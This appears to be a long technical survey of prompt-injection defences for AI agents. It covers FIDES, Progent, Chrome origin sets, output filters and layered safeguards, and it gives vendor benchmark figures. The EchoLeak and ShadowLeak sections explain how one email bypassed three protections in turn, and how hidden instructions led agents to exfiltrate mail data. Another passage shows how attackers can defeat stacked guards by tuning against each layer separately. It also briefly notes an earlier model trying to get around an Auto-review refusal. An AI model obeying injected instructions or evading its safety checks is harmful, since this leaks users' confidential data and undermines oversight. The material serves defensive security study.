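FIDES, a Microsoft system, also tracks where data came from, but the main model can choose each step as it goes. It labels every piece of data for integrity and confidentiality (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label is trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data.

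When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two. In the paper, $\sqcup$ denotes this combination.

FIDES can then check two rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as sending mail, may run only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted:

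$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_{a_1} \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_{a_n} = (\mathbf{T}, \_)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label of the decision to call the tool, $\ell_{a_1}$ to $\ell_{a_n}$ are the labels of the tool's arguments, and the blank stands for any confidentiality label. The second rule applies to information that leaves the system, and requires every recipient to have permission to read it. This rule can't prevent an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits what the agent can disclose.

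The first rule, applied simply, would make an agent nearly useless. The model's input takes the combined label of everything in it, so one untrusted email would make every later decision untrusted and block every consequential action. FIDES therefore hides a tool result in a variable if reading it would change the input's label, and lets the main model read all other results.

A user might ask the agent to summarise their emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. The main model stores the emails in one variable, has a quarantined model summarise them, stores the summary in a second variable, and sends its contents to the manager. The main model decides to send the message and chooses the recipient without reading any of the emails. The summary is untrusted, so the developer has to relax the first rule for the message body while keeping it for the recipient.

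FIDES also labels data by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, but free text could carry a whole set of instructions. A developer can therefore let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action while blocking untrusted free text from influencing it.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the rule checks off, practical attacks worked on all the designs that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables isn't enough by itself. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3% relative to the basic agent.

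FIDES's formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An outsider who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about private data. For example, if the agent opens a company's public website only when a private email mentions that company, the website's owner learns a little about the email. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would mean blocking nearly every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private.

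### Progent and permission rules for tools

CaMeL and FIDES both require developers to rebuild the agent. Progent goes between an existing agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe it as a way to give the agent only the permissions its task needs.

A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to the user Alice. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the user's task.

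Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. Some tasks need more permissions later. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read the mail and post the summary. The model that proposes these changes has read Alice's email, so an injected instruction could also cause it to propose changes.

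Progent handles this risk with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change that allows any new call needs approval. The developer chooses whether approval comes from a person, a fixed rule, or a setting that approves or refuses everything. In the example, if an injected instruction causes the policy-writing model to allow mail to a stranger, the solver detects the new permission and Progent requests approval.

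With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The attacks that still succeeded there mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent largely preserved utility in both tests.

But the main AgentDojo result doesn't test the solver's guarantee, because Shi, He and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every new permission, so the solver's check never stopped anything. The 1.0% rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every new permission, no attack succeeded. Refusing all new permissions was the safest automatic setting, but it would prevent the agent from finishing the task in Alice's email.

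*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's hand-written policies are prone to error and that its model-written updates depend on the model filtering out malicious instructions. This is fair for Progent with automatic approval, but if someone reviews each new permission, the system depends on that person's judgement.

### An adaptive test of Progent

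Progent's developers tried three kinds of adaptive attack on the policy-writing model and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks. In June 2026, researchers at the security company LaunchSafe published an independent test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo applications with every injection task and ran each pair three times.

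Their adaptive attack was meant to get the policy-writing model to allow the harmful action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

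Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its original level, and the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. LaunchSafe's researchers suspect that the milder wording, chosen to convince the policy-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The attack was also adapted by hand, which is much easier to defend against than the automated search that broke most of the twelve defences in 2025. The test included no optimised attack, and no attack that used only the tools the policy already allowed.

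The workspace results provide no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. In the remaining results, Progent reduces the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6% with the standard attack and 4% with the adaptive one.

Progent reduced utility far more in this test than in its developers' own test. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 27.1% of user tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it. Runs with Progent also used about 15 times as many model calls per task. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, so these losses may not apply to stronger models. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds its own security tools on the same approach.

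### Limiting which websites an agent can use

Browsers prevent one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that works across many sites could bypass this protection by reading a private page on one site and typing what it learned into another. Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, Chrome's attempt to restore the boundary between origins, which are roughly individual websites.

For each task, Chrome can keep a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't send that frame to the model. Data from the listed origins can go only to read-writable ones. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe, for example, would have no access to the user's bank, even if the recipe page contained an injected instruction to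 visit the bank's site.

Chrome enforces the lists in code, but a model helps decide what goes on them. When the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, Chrome's monitor, judges whether the site is relevant to the task, again without reading web content. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model writes unless it is a known public one, because an invented address could contain private data.

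The first release tracked only the read-writable list. Parker gives no attack success rate for either version. Even with better lists, the design can't fully protect private data on a website that also contains hostile text. In a webmail account, the attacker's message, the user's private mail and the send button are all on the same site. Origin sets could prevent the agent from taking the mail to another site, but not from forwarding it from within the account.

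### Searching the output for a known secret

Ordinary code can also check what a model writes. In April 2026, researchers from Swept AI and the University of Michigan tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an authentication token and a database ID, in a model's system prompt. An automated attacker then sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the replies. The attacker and the target model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

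The output filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. Alone or combined with other defences, it leaked nothing over 500 rounds or when the researchers repeated the test. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. A defence that screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a language model had a severe leak by round 39. The strongest prompt-based defence lasted until round 277.

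The output filter has a much easier task than a guard. The developer knows the three secrets, so the code only has to search each reply for them. An attacker can ask for a secret in endless ways, but the filter checks only the reply. It also gives the same result for the same reply every time.

Judging intent is harder because code can't do it by searching a message's text. The same message can be data theft if a stranger requested it by email and ordinary work if the user requested it.

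The test that recorded zero leaks could also have missed some, because the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the reply. The filter looked for the same exact match, so a model that encoded the secret or spelled it out one character at a time would have got past the filter without the test recording a leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. The attacker also typed directly to the model, so the test covered only direct injection.

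### Tasks that depend on what the data says

Code can most easily protect a task whose steps are known in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final response would work whatever the data contains. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can pass the emails on in a variable without reading them. An agent asked to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app has to read the list to find out what to do, so that task is data dependent.

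In a data-dependent task, the main model can't do the work without reading the list, but once it does, FIDES labels its later decisions as untrusted and a strict rule blocks them. Sometimes a limited answer from a quarantined model is enough. If a user asks the assistant to add any meeting invitations to the calendar, the quarantined model could answer yes or no to whether each email contains one. An attacker could then put an unwanted meeting on the calendar, but couldn't use the email to make the assistant forward private mail.

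That approach fails when the data determines which action the system should take, as when a user asks it to deal with whatever needs attention. CaMeL then asks the user what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* calls tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for such defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones code can secure.

Another response is to build less general agents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) proposes a restricted design for each of ten applications, from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. The researchers write that the patterns explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025). That restriction may be worthwhile for a company that needs an assistant to process invoices, but it is less so for a product sold as an assistant that can do anything.

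### Rules that someone has to write

A policy layer enforces only the rules it has, so small differences between rules matter. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four levels of rules on two small Qwen models, with 13 tasks and 156 attacks per defence and model. The simplest rules listed the tools the agent could use. The next two also checked arguments such as recipients, one carelessly and one thoroughly. The strictest allowed only what the user's particular task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

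| Rules | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careless argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Thorough argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Under the strictest rules, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of cases and the larger in 84%, so the protection came almost entirely from the code. The rules also raised the smaller model's completion rate on ordinary work from 50% to 71%, because they blocked unauthorised calls that it made by mistake.

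Careless and thorough checks did about equally well because these attacks were static. The researchers also wrote 33 variations on the attacker's calls, for example by disguising a web address or adding a second recipient. The careless checks would have allowed 18 of them, the thorough checks 6, and the task-specific permissions 1. On the larger model, a detector combined with marking of untrusted text stopped every static attack, which none of the rules did. This is weak evidence of how well that combination would work against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

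Even careful rules can let some attacks through. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. By AgentDojo's scoring, almost no harmful calls got past the checks, but the paper also reports attacks that the scoring missed. In the banking application, attackers redirected payments to payees the user already knew, and in nine workspace cases the agent deleted something because the attacker had asked. A rule that allows payments only to known payees prevents theft by a stranger, but it can't check whether a known payee should receive a particular payment.

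Users must also write security policies and keep them up to date, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such policies himself. Labels can also be wrong or missing. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats it as trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that FIDES's released version also treats unlabeled data as trusted by default.

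### False content in permitted actions

In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, all the attacks that got past the strictest rules came from one task. The user wanted a report on pressure readings, and the attacker wanted the report to contain a false statement. The agent was allowed to write the report, so the rules didn't block it. Stricter argument checks wouldn't help, because the tool and the file were correct and only the content was wrong. The true success rate may be higher, since an attack counted as successful only if the report used the attacker's exact phrase.

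The same gap affects the mail assistant. A hostile email can make the quarantined model omit a message from the summary or misreport what it says, and CaMeL will deliver the result to the user. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only change text. Progent's scope excludes them too, along with attacks that steer the agent towards one of several permitted choices, such as a particular hotel.

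Shi, He and colleagues removed two hotel attacks from AgentDojo before testing Progent. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could simply change the facts, which would fool a person as well. That is reasonable for a false price or a fake review, but an instruction to recommend the hotel regardless of its merits would not fool most people. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore leaves out some real prompt injections.

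### Users who approve everything

When a rule can't determine whether an action is safe, designers usually have the program ask the user. CaMeL can ask about an unknown recipient, and Progent can ask about a new permission. Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

Willison doubted in 2023 that asking users to approve actions would work. He argued that people use an assistant to avoid tedious work, so they will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a problem. Even experts make such mistakes, as when the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged in 2025.

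Asking users fewer questions should help, and only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, because the solver could accept the rest automatically. But a user who approves a new recipient still has to know whether the address is right. In the example with Bob, an attacker could register an address that looks like his, and the confirmation box would show nothing obviously wrong.

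Repeated requests also make human approval less reliable. A person who wrongly approves one harmful request in ten has about a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22, if the errors are independent. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model entirely under the attacker's control and a reviewer who at first caught 90% of harmful requests. With no other rules in place, the attacker eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Even when the reviewer never tired, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of runs.

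Refusing every request after the first reduced this figure to 17.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. Adding task-specific permissions as well stopped every severe action, however tired the reviewer became. The researchers assumed how the reviewer would behave, so these results don't show how often real people approve harmful requests. But they support using code to refuse the most damaging actions outright and asking the user only about the rest.

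## What several layers achieve together in deployed products

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, so companies combine several. How much the combination helps depends mainly on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a guard model misses 10% of attacks and a monitor behind it also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the monitor stops 90% of the attacks that get past the guard, so the pair misses 1%. If both miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

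Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If the two layers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the layers always fail together. In the example, the result is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$. A correlation of only 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate for independent layers.

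A second layer also adds false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails and their errors are independent, letting either layer block an email means the pair blocks about 2% of harmless emails. A developer could instead require both layers to agree, which cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises the share of missed attacks to 19%, from 10% for either layer alone.

Errors overlap when the layers have something in common. Two guards trained on the same public attack datasets will tend to be weak against attacks those datasets lack. A guard built on the same base model as the main model may misread the same languages or phrasing. If two models read the same hostile email, the attacker can include instructions aimed at both.

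Layers that receive different inputs are less likely to fail together. If an email contains an injection, a monitor that receives only the user's request and the proposed action never reads it, and a rule that checks the proposed recipient against the user's contacts doesn't depend on the email's wording. Chrome's critic is only partly independent of the planner it checks, because both are Gemini models, although the critic receives no web content.

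A low correlation between two layers' failures in a static test offers limited reassurance, because it describes only the attacks in that test. An attacker who adapts will look for texts that both layers miss. In the October 2025 study of twelve defences, an automated search found text that both got past a guard and redirected the main model.

Feedback about which layer stopped an attempt makes this search much easier. Suppose one text in 100 gets past the guard and, independently, one in 100 gets past the monitor. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 tries on average. But if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can fix the text for one layer without spoiling it for the other, each layer takes about 100 tries. The tries for the two layers then add up to about 200, rather than multiplying to 10,000 as the defender expected.

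### Repeated attempts

If an attack has a chance $p$ of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. Attempts on real models overlap too, though, so this formula usually gives too high a figure. Four results for Anthropic's Claude models show by how much:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
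|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks worked 9.4% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average would be 4.7%, and the attacker would succeed in 31% of scenarios after ten attempts and 50% after 100. These rates are fairly close to what Gray Swan measured. After many attempts, the success rate mostly reflects how many scenarios the attacker can break at all.

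The single-attempt rate of 4.7% is still a poor guide to safety. Email is almost free to send, so an attacker can send 100 messages to one inbox or one each to 100 people. A developer who looked only at that rate would greatly underestimate how many of a persistent attacker's attempts could succeed.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to get past added safeguards. The 78.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 is without those safeguards, and VentureBeat reports 57.1% with them after 200 attempts. The same article reports that in a constrained coding environment, no attack on the model succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so the kind of work the agent was doing mattered more than the added safeguards.

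### EchoLeak, an attack that passed every layer

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search the emails and files its user has access to. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instruction in the email, and produce an answer that sent some of the data to the attacker.

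Three protections stood in the way, as Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe:

| Protection | Type | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | Guard model | The email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | Ordinary code | It did not recognise every form of link |
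| A rule that let Copilot's window load content only from approved addresses | Ordinary code | An approved Microsoft service could pass a request on to an outside address |

The main model could also have ignored the email, but it did not.

These protections work in very different ways, so their errors should have had little in common, which would have helped against an attacker who sent the same text repeatedly. The Aim researchers instead found a separate way past each protection and combined them in one email. When they had bypassed only the classifier and the link filter, the user still had to click a link for the attack to work. Bypassing the third protection removed that step.

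The attack leaked data through an image's web address, as Willison had warned in 2023. Microsoft had the restriction he had proposed, which allowed only approved sites, but the attack bypassed it through one approved service. A monitor that checked only tool calls would also have missed the attack, because the data left through the answer itself.

The attack exposed anything in Copilot's context, which could include internal files and messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim's researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed the fix in May. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the weakness in the wild. Reddy and Gujral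 call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that extracted data from an AI product in use, but the known extraction took place in tests by Aim's researchers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both describe a network attack that needs no privileges or user action.

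Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside email and internal documents could have blocked the attack. One of their suggestions, wrapping outside text in tags, would only make the attack less likely to work. A stronger measure is to keep outsiders' emails out of the context when Copilot is working with confidential files, because then the wording of the emails doesn't matter. Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to do this in some situations. The drawback is that Copilot will sometimes leave out an email the user needed.

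A related attack, ShadowLeak, used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request to the attacker's address came from OpenAI's servers, so security layers on employees' computers could not have stopped it, and it might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the company's security software.

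### Google Workspace

Google's office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs, combines a hardened Gemini model with several other layers. Gavish describes three groups of them. In the first, a central policy engine applies fixed rules, which can require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict which tools the agent may use one after another. The second consists of trained classifiers, and the third of language models instructed to look for attacks.

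Some of these layers take longer to update than others. Google can respond to a new attack by changing the policy engine's configuration, for example to block a particular pattern of text. Retraining a classifier takes longer. The block will probably stop only close copies of the attack, but it gives the team time to improve the other layers.

Google finds new attacks through human testers, automated attack searches, public reports and a reward programme for outside researchers. It also invites researchers to attack unreleased features at live events. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a central catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variations, which Google uses to retrain the classifiers, revise the instructions for the language models and harden Gemini.

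This is an efficient way to improve every layer at once, but it gives the layers a shared source of errors. If the catalogue contains nothing like a new attack, the classifiers and Gemini may both miss it. The fixed rules are less vulnerable, because a rule that requires confirmation before a certain action applies even to attacks nobody has catalogued.

To measure a new defence, Google simulates attacks on several Workspace applications with the defence on and then off. The comparison shows what the defence adds to the layers already in place, which is more useful than its detection rate alone. Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no figures. The simulated attacks come from the same expanded catalogue, so the results are better evidence about variations on known attacks than about new ones.

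Public results for Gemini 2.5 suggest that combining defenses can add a lot of protection. In the calendar scenario, adding a warning to the prompt cut the success rate of the strongest attack on the hardened model from 94.6% to 6.2%. Google DeepMind recommends combining hardened models, checks on inputs and outputs, and system-wide limits.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the protections around the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injected instructions, and also trained it to keep completing legitimate tasks.

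In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, commands normally run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect. When the agent requests to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a second model called Auto-review judges whether they are safe. Auto-review can block a command and instruct the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Auto-review resembles Chrome's critic and has the same weakness if the agent keeps trying. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra never tried to get around a refusal, unlike its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

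OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for misaligned behaviour. This monitor may flag an agent that follows a stranger's instruction, though it isn't specifically a defence against prompt injection. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode uses code to restrict outgoing network requests.

Another layer is the confirmation policy, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as making purchases or sending certain messages. The policy is a set of instructions to the model, so it works only if the model follows them. Google's policy engine, by contrast, can require confirmation regardless of what the model decides.

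OpenAI measured what the confirmation policy adds in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. These tests cover unintended actions in general, not just prompt injection:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
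| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's. One likely reason is that Astra had already learned to pause before the actions the policy covers. Its remaining mistakes may come from failing to recognise that an action is risky, in which case it also wouldn't recognise that the policy applies. More instructions to the same model make a poor second layer because they tend to fail in the same cases as the model's own judgment.

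### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and adds safeguards when it deploys them. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions real-time monitoring and prompt-injection probes, which probably read the model's activations as PIShield does. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026), Anthropic has also introduced a monitoring classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and an open-source sandbox that sets limits in code and that customers' security teams can inspect.

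Outsiders also attack the products through a live bug bounty. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on this bounty, which covers several ways of using Anthropic's models.

Anthropic has published a direct comparison of two generations of safeguards in Claude for Chrome, its browser agent. The attacker was an automated one that tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded:

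| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% of the attacks that got past each model. The old safeguards stopped about 22% of those attacks for the two Sonnet models, but only 8% for Haiku and 5% for Opus. This pattern is consistent with overlapping errors, where the attacks that beat a more resistant model are also harder for the safeguards to catch. The evidence is weak, because each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts and the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be due to chance.

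A product can contain more than one main model, and they may not be equally resistant to prompt injection. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, can work as a cheaper assistant to Opus 5.5 on coding tasks. Pogorelec reports that Haiku largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Opus on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. If Haiku includes an instruction from a hostile file in its report to Opus, Opus's resistance helps only if Opus treats the report as untrusted data.

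### Current figures

The newest numbers come from the developers, from Gray Swan and from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security products.

Gray Swan selects attacks from its public competitions and replays them on other models. The attackers therefore wrote their text for a different model from the one being tested, and couldn't revise it when it failed. OpenAI's results use 1,810 attacks from the competitions of early 2026. These attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and their goals include stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The results for "15 attempts" estimate how often at least one of 15 attacks would work.

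PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark from realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and generated attacks on them using methods its researchers had found in real incidents or products. The benchmark allows five attempts per case and runs every model at medium reasoning effort.

| Test | Who attacked | Who measured | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
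| Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent | Adaptive attacker | Anthropic | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Anthropic | Not given | 0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's report on Opus 5 | Replayed attacks | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 15 | Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
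| Gray Swan benchmark in OpenAI's report on Astra | Competition participants, replayed | Gray Swan with OpenAI | 15 | Astra with safeguards 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection | GPT-Red, an automated attacker | OpenAI | Rate per attempt | Astra 0.21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks generated by PromptArmor | PromptArmor | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 4.3%, Astra 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 10.0%, Opus 5 10.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3% |

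VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the figures for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for Opus 5 as a browser agent. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark results from Anthropic's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, on every prompt injection test, so the Opus 5 figures should be a reasonable guide to the newer model.

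The browser results are the best evidence here that layers help. With Opus 4.8, the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that had got past the model. But these figures don't show whether the safeguards' errors were independent of the model's. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the safeguards' miss rate on attacks that beat the model with their miss rate on attacks the model resisted.

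Attackers failed against Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios, but they might still be able to succeed in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. The title of The Decoder's article overstates this result.

Newer models have also improved on outside tests. In FrontierBreach, Astra's attack success rate is less than a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7. The average over the first 21 models was 34.9%, so a developer's choice of model still makes a large difference.

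### Why the figures can't be compared across companies

Gray Swan's attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, even though the number of attempts is the same. The selection of attacks probably differs, and the settings may too. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% therefore doesn't establish that Opus is four times as resistant. On FrontierBreach, which tested both models on the same cases, the rate was higher for Opus, at 10.0% compared with 7.6% for Astra. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the difference could be chance, and the results don't support a fourfold advantage for either model.

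The order of models from the same company can reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded more often against Sol (3.77%) than against the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). On the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used, Sol was the most robust of the three.

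How testers count attempts greatly affects the attack success rate. Astra's rate is 0.21% in OpenAI's internal test and 8.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, about 40 times as high. If attempts were independent, 0.21% per attempt would become 3.1% over 15 attempts, so counting could explain a large part of the gap. Differences in the attacks and tasks would have to explain the rest. OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the attacker used in the internal test.

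Companies also differ in which layers they enable for testing. OpenAI gave Gray Swan a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Most published tests of Haiku 5.5 left out Anthropic's extra production safeguards, according to Pogorelec, though the tests with adaptive attackers were run both with and without them. Results can be as far apart as 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so a comparison that mixes the two may mostly measure the safeguards.

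Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. Without safeguards, Anthropic's browser agent had an attack success rate of 8.0% with Opus 4.5 and 31.5% with the later Opus 4.8. But on the later test, the older Sonnet 4.6 did even worse, at 50.7%, so Anthropic probably made the attacks harder between the two tests while its models kept improving. OpenAI has also changed its testing, dropping two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them to be told apart.

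Those who run the tests also have an interest in the results. Developers choose which tests to publish, and PromptArmor's business benefits from evidence that models are vulnerable. FrontierBreach has the advantage of testing every model on the same tasks with the same number of attempts, but its attacks are PromptArmor's own, and a model that resists them could still be vulnerable to other kinds.

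OpenAI's figures count successful attempts in test environments, and TechRepublic points out that they don't give the chance that a particular product will be breached. The same is true of the other percentages. That chance also depends on how often attackers target the product, what the agent has permission to do, and whether anyone notices the failed attempts. EchoLeak would have been hard to predict from a success rate for Copilot's model, since two of the three protections it bypassed were ordinary code.
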